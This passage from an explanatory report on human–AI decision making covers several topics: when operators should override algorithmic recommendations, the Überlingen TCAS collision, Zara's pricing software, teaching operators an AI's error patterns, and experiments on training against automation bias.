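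*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites an analysis of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where small adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate and larger ones to improve them. People may make large adjustments when they know something definite, such as an upcoming promotion, and small ones when the forecast just looks a bit off. If so, limiting the size of adjustments would block the most useful ones.

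Allowing small adjustments can still reduce the average error if it persuades enough people to use the tool. Suppose the average error is 20 units for an unaided person, 10 for the tool, and 11 for the tool after small adjustments. If allowing adjustments raises the share of people using the tool from 50% to 75%, the average error falls from 15 to about 13. But if everyone already has to use the tool, allowing adjustments raises the error from 10 to 11.

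Operators can also contribute to the recommendation before it appears. *When Will Workers Follow Algorithm* (2020), the paper on the Japanese vending experiment, reports that workers followed the advice more willingly once the algorithm took their forecasts into account. Research reviewed in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) suggests asking people for an adjustment based on their private information rather than for a complete forecast. A worker who knows that the school next to a vending machine is closed for the week can then report the expected drop in sales without estimating what the software already predicts well.

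### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

In a *decide-first* design, the operator records a judgement, then sees the recommendation and may revise it. The design is meant to make operators examine the evidence before the recommendation can influence them, but it takes their time on every case, including easy cases.

In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who had already formed a view tended to stick to it, whether or not the AI was right. When their first answer differed from the AI's, their final answer was right about 52% of the time on average. They would have been right about 38% of the time if they had always kept their first answer, and about 62% if they had always switched to the AI's.

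But they switched to a wrong AI answer only 20% of the time, while Lyell and colleagues' students, who saw alerts while they were still prescribing, followed 64% of the false ones. This may be because deciding first protects people from bad advice, but the tasks and the people differed too much to be sure. If so, the design suits decisions where following a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a right one. It also records what the operator would have done alone, so the employer can see when a recommendation changed someone's mind.

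### When one source must win

Some emergencies leave no time to fill in a form or reconsider. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues a *resolution advisory*, which instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Above 20,000 feet, the advisory comes about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the system's designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. A crew that does the opposite of its own advisory therefore undermines the other crew's too.

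On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying passengers from Moscow and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only air traffic controller on duty at his post in Zurich was moving between two radar screens, and maintenance work had disabled the telephone system and a visual collision warning. An accident review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, gives the sequence of events:

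| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb". The copilot points this out, but the commander replies that the controller is guiding them down | TCAS: "descend". The crew begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic to the right, but the Boeing is coming from the left | |
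| 13 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 5 | The copilot says again that TCAS is telling them to climb | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Each crew followed its training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also said pilots should follow TCAS when the two conflicted. DHL's manual drew on FAA guidance, which clearly told crews to respond to an advisory at once. The German investigators concluded that the international rules and the companies' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory.

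The planes collided because their crews followed different sources. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it, although the controller had acted too late to guarantee the required distance between them.

There were good reasons to give TCAS priority. It issues an advisory only when other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and it coordinates both aircraft. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given. In January 2001, a controller in Japan had confused two flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft to descend. Its crew obeyed despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft was descending as TCAS had instructed. The crews saw each other and avoided a collision, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously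 injured nine people.

In October 2002, the German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, to give TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November. *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, states that pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must immediately tell the controller if doing so makes them depart from that instruction.

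Pilots still often fail to comply. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering nine million flight hours. Pilots' responses to a first advisory were:

| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
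| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The eight-second figures are partly a result of strict scoring. An aircraft that is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when it receives an instruction to climb can't reach the required climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute within eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, added a method that allows for this. It gives the pilot five seconds to react and then expects the vertical speed to change by about 483 feet per minute every second, with a tolerance of 300 feet per minute. The minimum acceptable speed after eight seconds is then

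−2,000 + (3 × 483) − 300 ≈ −850 feet per minute

so the pilot counts as complying even though the aircraft is still descending at up to about 850 feet per minute. Scoring doesn't explain away the whole problem, however. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that in the revised analysis about half of pilots failed to reach the required speed after a climb or descend advisory, despite a generous margin. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory, and that airline crews generally complied better than cargo, military and business-jet crews.

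The radar data can't show why pilots didn't comply. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation for which Drozdowski and Michalski did their work, also surveyed 3,800 pilots with IATA. The pilots reported that 15% of advisories were not followed, mostly because the pilot could see the other aircraft. In those cases, pilots were overriding TCAS based on private information, which the rule forbids.

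Lack of practice may also contribute. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. *TCAS RA Survey* reported that about 5% of the pilots in events where an advisory was not followed had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training covered some of the rarer and perhaps more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time.

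### Fitting recommendations to the operator

Engineers have also changed the instructions TCAS gives pilots. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but some did the reverse. Version 7.1, published in 2008, replaced it with "Level off, level off". In response to the Überlingen collision and the near miss in Japan, this version was also made more likely to reverse its instructions when two aircraft were climbing or descending together. Even with the new wording, pilots in the 2020 analysis responded to about 40% of level-off advisories by moving in the wrong direction.

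Other designers have tried to predict when people will depart from a recommendation. At Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, an algorithm recommends a box for each warehouse order, but packers sometimes choose a different one. Sun and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021), ran a large field experiment with an algorithm that anticipated and accounted for these changes. If a packer is going to reject a tight box and fetch a bigger one, it may be quicker to recommend the bigger box first. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* cites the experiment as evidence that such an algorithm is valuable.

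This approach suits cases where the operator's preference is sensible or harmless. If a hiring tool learned which applicants a prejudiced manager would reject and stopped recommending them, the manager would agree with it more often, but the hiring would be no better.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) argues more generally that software should take into account how likely people are to follow its advice. For example, a shortcut might save a driver ten minutes if they take every turn correctly, but add twenty if they miss one. The best decision is to take the shortcut and follow every turn. But if the driver follows every turn only 60% of the time, recommending the shortcut adds two minutes on average, so the main road is better advice.

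McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, put this idea into mathematical form. Let R be the recommendation, D the operator's decision, and Y the value of the outcome that follows from each. When the software always gives a recommendation,

E[Y(D)] = E[Y(R)] + E[Y(D) − Y(R)]

The first term on the right is the average result if the recommendations took effect automatically. The second is the gain or loss from people departing from them. Designers usually try to maximise only the first term, but the overall result depends on both.

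McLaughlin and Spiess also let the software give no recommendation. Suppose a manager assesses two groups of job applicants of equal size. For the first group, the manager is right 90% of the time and the software 80%. For the second, the manager is right 50% of the time and the software 70%. The manager alone averages 70%, and the software alone averages 75%. If the software makes recommendations only for the second group, and the manager always follows them, the average rises to 80%.

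McLaughlin and Spiess tested several algorithms in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best one assumed that people would follow a recommendation only when they were unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than people without help and than any of the algorithms would have made alone. Designing that algorithm required some idea of where people tend to go wrong, so an employer copying the method would first need data on how its operators decide without the tool.

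A system *abstains* when it gives no recommendation. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice every time. Others were told that the system was selective, then received advice only some of the time. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right.

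When the AI gave advice only in some cases, people who considered themselves financially expert were more likely to accept it, while people who felt less expert tended to accept it less. The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort. Confident people have to keep weighing the AI's advice against their own judgment, and they get a break when it abstains. When they received advice every time, they accepted it less as the experiment went on, although the advice was just as good. When the AI abstains, less confident people lose help they wanted and have to decide alone.

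The experiment withheld advice at random, so it measured only how people reacted to a selective system. A system that withheld its least reliable advice could also improve the average quality of the advice it gave. But operators might take missing advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, so the system should show when it has withheld advice.

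## Teaching operators what the system can and cannot do

An override rule works only if operators have some idea of which recommendations to doubt. An employer can teach part of this before they start, through a briefing and guided examples. The briefing should cover the system's goal, the data it lacks, how often it is wrong, where it is wrong, and what the last update changed. Suppose a shop uses software that recommends how many loaves of bread to order each day:

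| Topic | What to tell the shop manager | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | It maximises profit, so it will sometimes let the shop sell out | Raising the order whenever the shelf is empty |
| Missing data | It uses past sales and the weather forecast, but knows nothing about local events | Adjusting for rain that the software has already counted |
| How often it is wrong | It comes within ten loaves on four days in five, and managers do so on three | Preferring a hunch to a better forecast |
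| Where it is wrong | It usually orders too much in school holidays | Following it in August |
| Last update | Since March it has allowed for bank holidays | Continuing to correct for them by hand |

A general warning helps much less. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study received one about the prescribing alerts, but it didn't indicate which alerts to doubt.

### The system's goal

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, holds a clearance sale at the end of each season. One manager per country decides each week which products to mark down. In 2008 Zara tested software that forecast demand and recommended prices, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software in other countries and expected managers to follow its recommendations voluntarily.

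*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in Zara's winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61% of the software's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in countries where franchises ran them. When managers departed from the recommendations, they usually chose a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

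The software maximised revenue, but the managers were used to clearing stock. Their old weekly reports showed how long each group of products would take to sell out at the current rate, and managers usually marked a group down if it would not sell out before the sale ended. These goals can conflict. If a store has 100 coats and can sell 80 at €40 or all 100 at €30, the higher price brings in €3,200 instead of €3,000 but leaves 20 coats unsold. A manager who thinks the job is to sell every coat will think the €40 recommendation is a mistake.

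The managers' decisions fit this explanation. They were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week a product would take to sell out. Their pay already rose with revenue, and the software showed them a new revenue forecast whenever they changed a price. But its screen copied the layout of the old reports, so the stock figures stayed prominent.

Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added each manager's revenue so far, as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. A score of 43 is hard to interpret alone, but a manager who also sees last year's 47 can tell that this year is going worse. After the second change, franchise managers followed the software more often, by about 9.5 percentage points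 relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence by 15 points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by nearly 5. Part of this may be chance, since unusually high and low scores tend to drift back towards the average. Zara also made each change everywhere at once, so the study had no untouched group for comparison. Managers of Zara's own stores had asked for the changes and may have responded to them too, in which case the comparison with them understates the effect. Revenue was higher in 2013 than in 2010, but things other than the screen could have raised it. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of recommendations on average.

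IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* advises companies to explain the reasoning behind recommendations that contradict an old rule of thumb and to compare the forecast results of different choices. The coat example would do both for Zara.

A briefing should also say when the tool is most useful. Zara's managers had long merged price categories to give themselves fewer decisions, although the 2008 pilot suggested that merging them too quickly reduced revenue. Each extra category made managers 2.6 points more likely to depart from the software in Zara-owned countries, but 1.5 points less likely in franchises. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers may have understood that the software was meant for the more complex problems.

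### What the system doesn't know

Operators can improve on a good tool when they have information it lacks, as the car-parts merchants did about new parts. But they can't tell what the tool lacks unless someone tells them what data it uses.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to give the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they had valuable private information. The researchers call this *naïve advice weighting*. If w is the weight on the algorithm,

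final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast

Suppose a planner always gives the software a weight of one half. For the first product, the planner has no information that the software lacks. For the second, the planner also knows that a rival's promotion will reduce sales by about 60.

| | No private information | Knows about the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 100 | 100 |
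| Planner's own forecast | 140 | 50 |
| Planner's final forecast | 120 | 75 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 40 |
| Error | 20 | 35 |

The planner should have left the first forecast alone and changed the second one much more. A different fixed weight wouldn't have corrected both forecasts. Always following the software gives errors of 0 and 60, and always ignoring it gives errors of 40 and 10. If the planner had started from the software's forecast each time and subtracted 60 for the promotion, both forecasts would have been right.

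In the experiment, naïve advice weighting increased prediction error by 20–61%. Telling participants which data the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it used the data. In another experiment, the researchers cut the error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

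In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) prove that asking people only for such an adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking them for a complete forecast, because people make random errors.

Private information can also mislead people, as it misled the worse bail judges. A briefing should therefore list the data the tool uses and the kinds of outside information that have improved past decisions.

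### How often the system is wrong

An operator judging from a photograph whether a person is over 21 might put the chance at 50%. An AI that is right 80% of the time for both age groups then classifies the person as over 21. That result is four times as likely if the person is over 21 (80% against 20%), so the operator's odds should rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. An operator who started at 30% should end up at about 63%.

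*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; "DGP" stands for "data-generating process"), an experiment with a task of this kind, suggests that people given bare advice by an opaque algorithm don't update in this way. They tended to stay close to their first judgement, to a degree that depended on their confidence, and they responded to the advice differently depending on whether it agreed with them. Participants got no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned how reliable the AI was.

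People who aren't told how accurate a model is estimate its accuracy from whatever they can see. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, by Lu and Yin, reports three randomised experiments in which people relied more on a model the more often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. This is a poor test of accuracy because those cases tend to be easy. A model can agree with a doctor about every obvious fracture and still be unreliable on faint ones.

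Accuracy figures for the tool alone may not be enough. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people underused AI predictions more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they doubted the AI. An operator may accept that the tool is right 85% of the time but believe that they are right 95% of the time. The briefing should therefore show how often operators are right on the same kind of case without the tool. It should also give separate figures for cases where the tool raises an alert and cases where it does not.

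### Where the system is wrong

An overall accuracy figure doesn't tell the operator which recommendations to override. For that, the operator needs to recognise the kinds of case in which the tool tends to fail. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way of finding these cases and turning them into lessons. *Onboarding* here means a training session before people start work with an AI. The method has four steps:

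1. **Collect decisions.** People do the task without the AI and, in a separate study, with it but without training. The records show how often people and the AI are right, and when people choose to rely on it.
2. **Find regions.** Software arranges the cases so that similar ones lie close together, then looks for groups in which people would do better by changing their habits. A group must be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice, to use the AI or to ignore it, must suit most of the cases in it.
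3. **Describe them.** A language model describes what the cases in a group have in common. The software then looks for counterexamples, such as cases outside the group that fit the description, and the model uses them to refine its wording.
4. **Teach them.** People learn the descriptions as rules for when to use the AI, and try them out on practice cases with feedback.

The second step compares the errors people would make if they followed a rule with the errors they make now. Suppose a group contains 50 pictures of junctions at night. People get 20 of them wrong when they rely on the AI as they normally do, but would get only 8 wrong if they ignored it. The rule "ignore the AI at night" then has a gain of 12. If people already ignored the AI at night, the gain would be zero, however bad the AI was, and teaching them the rule would waste their time.

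Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on people looking for traffic lights in noisy road images. Onboarding improved their accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. In a second test, people used a language model to help them answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on many subjects, and onboarding had no effect. Showing people advice on when to use the AI, without onboarding them first, made their results worse.

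In an earlier version of the method, from 2022, people had to work out the descriptions for themselves. Only half got them right, and that half performed better afterwards. Knowing the descriptions may have helped them, or they may have been more careful people. Either way, a trainer shouldn't count on operators to spot a pattern from examples alone.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why onboarding had failed on the exam questions. One possibility was that the model's errors followed no pattern worth teaching. To check, they used two measures for any group of similar cases:

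coverage = AI errors in the group / all AI errors

error ratio = AI errors in the group / AI successes in the group

Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. A group of 60 cases that contains 40 of those errors has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 2 (40 wrong answers to 20 right ones), so it is well worth teaching. A group called "difficult problems", with 600 cases and 150 errors, has a coverage of 75% but an error ratio of only 0.33. People who avoided the AI on all those problems would lose three right answers for every wrong one they avoided. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the AI must be wrong in at least a third of a group's cases. They note that a hospital might choose a lower limit.

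By this standard there was plenty to teach. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Mozannar and colleagues had used, exceeded the limit in every MMLU mathematics subject and in two health subjects, which accounted for 37% of its errors on health questions. But the pattern-finding software did not recover these known patterns accurately, so the people in the original study may have learned poor rules. A stronger language model, asked to describe what the wrong answers had in common, came closer to the known patterns.

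The original study had also judged onboarding by how many questions people got right with the AI's help, and found no benefit on this task. Stringham and colleagues used the same task but asked people to predict whether the AI would get a question right, and found that teaching them its failure patterns helped. Someone can know that the AI is bad at algebra and still be unable to do the algebra. Lessons about the AI's weak spots should therefore include what to do when it is likely to be wrong, such as asking a colleague or looking the answer up.

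### What the last update changed

Lessons about a tool's weak spots go out of date when the tool changes. Stringham and colleagues also looked at 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five error-prone skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later and better model, had one, which accounted for 11%. Someone who had learned GPT-3.5 Turbo's weaknesses would have avoided using GPT-4o on at least four skills where the warning no longer applied. GPT-4o was also harder to teach people about, because 89% of its errors fell outside its one error-prone skill.

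An update can also introduce behaviour that operators have never heard of. The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that thousands of pilots already flew, entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted automatically rather than making a recommendation, but pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column or cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and pilots of the previous 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session.

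On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS again and again. The crew kept bringing the nose back up but never identified the cause, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The NTSB later criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

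The missing information was probably not the only cause. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, cut the power to the motor and reached their destination. After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the procedure. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing a similar fault did cut the power, but at their speed they couldn't move the tail surface by hand. The power later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA required simulator training and software changes before it let the MAX carry passengers again.

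Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend that designers who depart from an established design make the change clear to people who know the old one. These people may need the explanation more than newcomers do, because they have habits that worked with the old design.

Kahn and colleagues also describe how Tesla handled an update to Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers the car. In December 2023, after US regulators investigated a long series of crashes, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software remotely. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla provided no training, only a written summary that drivers could easily skip. Drivers could also ignore some of the new safety features. Regulators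 opened an investigation into the update in April 2024.

Without training, drivers learn about the system by using it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers began to misunderstand or misuse such systems after only a few trips. People who know the rules may still break them. Shortly before the fatal Florida crash in 2016, Tesla's president tested the system and reported missing exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, adding that he knew this wasn't a recommended use. An employer can do more than Tesla did by keeping an updated tool locked until each operator has worked through a few cases in which it now behaves differently.

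### General lessons about AI

An organisation with many AI tools may prefer one general course to a separate briefing for each tool, particularly where the law requires staff to be AI-literate. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied general lessons of this kind for members of the public, and more recent trials have studied doctors. In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, Pakistani doctors who had taken a 20-hour course still did worse when some of the chatbot's advice was wrong.

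A newer trial gave doctors much less preparation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) gave 13 Spanish family doctors a 30-minute introduction to the simulation, then asked them to hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, an AI assistant followed the conversation and suggested diagnoses on screen. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

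When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations. In the other consultations, the assistant ran without the doctors seeing its suggestions, and their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time. The first figure alone would therefore greatly overstate how many mistakes the AI caused. The trial was small, so the 17-point gap could have been due to chance. One of the researchers' listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

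Like the Pakistani trial, this one had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show how much a course helps. A general course can teach people that chatbots make things up, but a doctor looking at a plausible diagnosis needs to know whether the specific tool is weak on that kind of patient. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' sales-forecasting experiment, a list of the algorithm's inputs was enough to reduce errors noticeably. Forecasting sales is much simpler than diagnosis, so a similar list might help doctors less.

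### Novices and experts

Operators with little experience of the work can do well simply by accepting a strong tool's recommendations. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort and not their talent. An AI that judged the same cases was right 80% of the time. Without the AI, both groups scored roughly 70%. When the AI gave its verdict and highlighted the words that supported it, the online group scored 76.2% and the tutors 70.7%.

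The tutors did worse because they often overrode correct verdicts. They followed only 65% of wrong verdicts, compared with 79% for the online group. But correct verdicts were four times as common, so the tutors made more errors by rejecting correct verdicts than they avoided by rejecting wrong ones. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict. Teaching people to do that would still be a bad idea if a wrong verdict could seriously harm someone, because nobody would catch the AI's mistakes.

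Chen and colleagues also tested whether written explanations of each verdict helped. People who saw them were more likely to follow wrong verdicts, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They also took four or five seconds longer over each case than people who saw only the verdict. Explaining each recommendation is therefore a poor substitute for teaching people beforehand where the tool fails.

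Novices gain less from algorithmic advice when they need skill to act on it. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied IT support staff who fixed some problems in their usual way and others with an algorithm that listed likely solutions. Only staff with moderate experience fixed significantly more problems with the algorithm. The least and most experienced staff tended to ignore its advice even when it was correct. Novices struggled to tell whether a proposed solution was right and how to use it. Experts were the best at judging the advice, but they trusted their own understanding of the company's systems more than the algorithm. They also felt more responsible for any damage that following its advice might cause.

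Novices and experts need different briefings. Novices first need to learn enough about the work to recognise a sensible solution, which a lesson about the algorithm can't teach them. Experts, who already know this, need to see how their own results compare with the tool's on the problems they handle. They also need their employer to tell them who will be held responsible if they follow a reasonable recommendation and something breaks.

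## Practising on system failures

Operators who have been told in a briefing that a tool sometimes fails may still not notice when it does. An employer can also plant failures in training for them to experience. This takes more work than a warning, because someone has to choose the failures, build them into realistic cases and show trainees what they missed. Researchers in Berlin tested whether the extra work is worthwhile.

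### The spacecraft-cabin experiment

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), taught 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft cabin. Five automatic subsystems controlled conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, identified the fault and suggested a repair, which the student carried out.

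Students could check the aid at any time by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last four minutes. Each reading vanished after ten seconds, so the log of clicks recorded what each student had looked at. The students also had to write down one reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, which left them less time for checking.

The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day they learned to use it, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly through ten practice faults. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. After every 20 minutes of practice, the researchers told the students how well they had detected the faults, to make sure they knew about any missed alarms.

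Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly. It missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and practised on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
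| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had practised handled the first missed alarm much better. They also looked up more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14, so they were more likely to find a fault on their own. The two groups performed alike on the second missed alarm, presumably because the others had learned the same lesson from the first. In a real cabin the first missed alarm could be fatal, so it is better for operators to experience it in a simulator.

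The percentages come from groups of only about ten people each. The gap at the first missed alarm is too big to put down to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

Practising on missed alarms did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, and roughly three-quarters of each group sent the wrong repair order. The students who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

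### A drill for each kind of failure

In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) had the aid give some students wrong diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues report that these students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. But they did not check the cabin any more often while the aid was silent.

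In each experiment, students became more suspicious only of the function that had failed in training. In Meyer's terms, missed alarms made them rely less on the aid's silence, and wrong diagnoses made them comply less readily with its advice. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an automated aid and the ways in which each can fail. For hospital prescribing software, that could mean three drills:

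| Failure | Practice case | What the trainee has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm | The software accepts two medicines that are dangerous together | Find the danger without an alert |
| False alarm | The software flags a safe medicine | Look it up and prescribe it anyway |
| Wrong advice | The software rightly flags a dose as too high, but suggests one that is too low | Work out the right dose |

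Operators' distrust can spread from a function that failed to others, as it did in work by Muir and Moray that Bahner and colleagues cite. Even so, a trainer can't count on training for one failure to prepare operators for a different one.

### The first failure and the second

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a newer version of the cabin simulation to study what people learn from a single wrong diagnosis. They told 88 students that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

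Only 4.5% of the students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed the final one, compared with 20.4% of the others. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference.

Students easily discovered the early error because, if they sent the wrong repair order, the alarm stayed red and they had to control the subsystem by hand until they found the right one. Their trust in the aid then fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They did not check the aid less as their trust recovered. Over the two hours, they looked up 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen it fail. An employer who asks operators how far they trust a tool may therefore learn little about whether they still check it.

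### Checking without noticing

Some people follow wrong advice even after looking at the evidence against it. In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked up every reading they needed to reject it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports another experiment in which 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had first checked it completely.

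The log shows that these students spent their usual time on each reading even when the readings contradicted the aid, whereas students who caught the error spent longer. Those who missed it seem to have gone through the routine of checking without taking in what they saw.

To test this explanation, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The remaining student remembered all the conflicting evidence but could not clearly explain why they had followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar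 gaps in memory.

A trainer who only checks whether trainees opened the right screens would therefore pass some who had noticed nothing. A possible remedy is to have trainees say what a reading should be if the advice is right, and then what it actually is. The Berlin experiments did not test this remedy.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey worked on both the review and the experiments. The findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18.2% of the students who had practised on missed alarms still overlooked each of the later ones. An employer may still want a drill that cuts an error rate from 20% to 5%, but also needs another safeguard if even a few errors would be disastrous.

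The experiments are also consistent with a more pessimistic reading of the review. They tested students soon after the failure, on the same kind of failure, in a simulation where the aid failed often (on 3 of 14 faults in the missed-alarm experiment). Someone whose tool is right thousands of times in a row may stop checking it, however good the training was.

Drills could also make operators distrust everything the tool recommends. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations, and a drill leads operators to override 80% of the wrong ones instead of 20%, but also 5% of the correct ones instead of 1%. Over 10,000 recommendations, they would override 60 more wrong ones and 396 more correct ones. The drill would reduce total harm only if following a wrong recommendation is more than 6.6 times as harmful as overriding a correct one.

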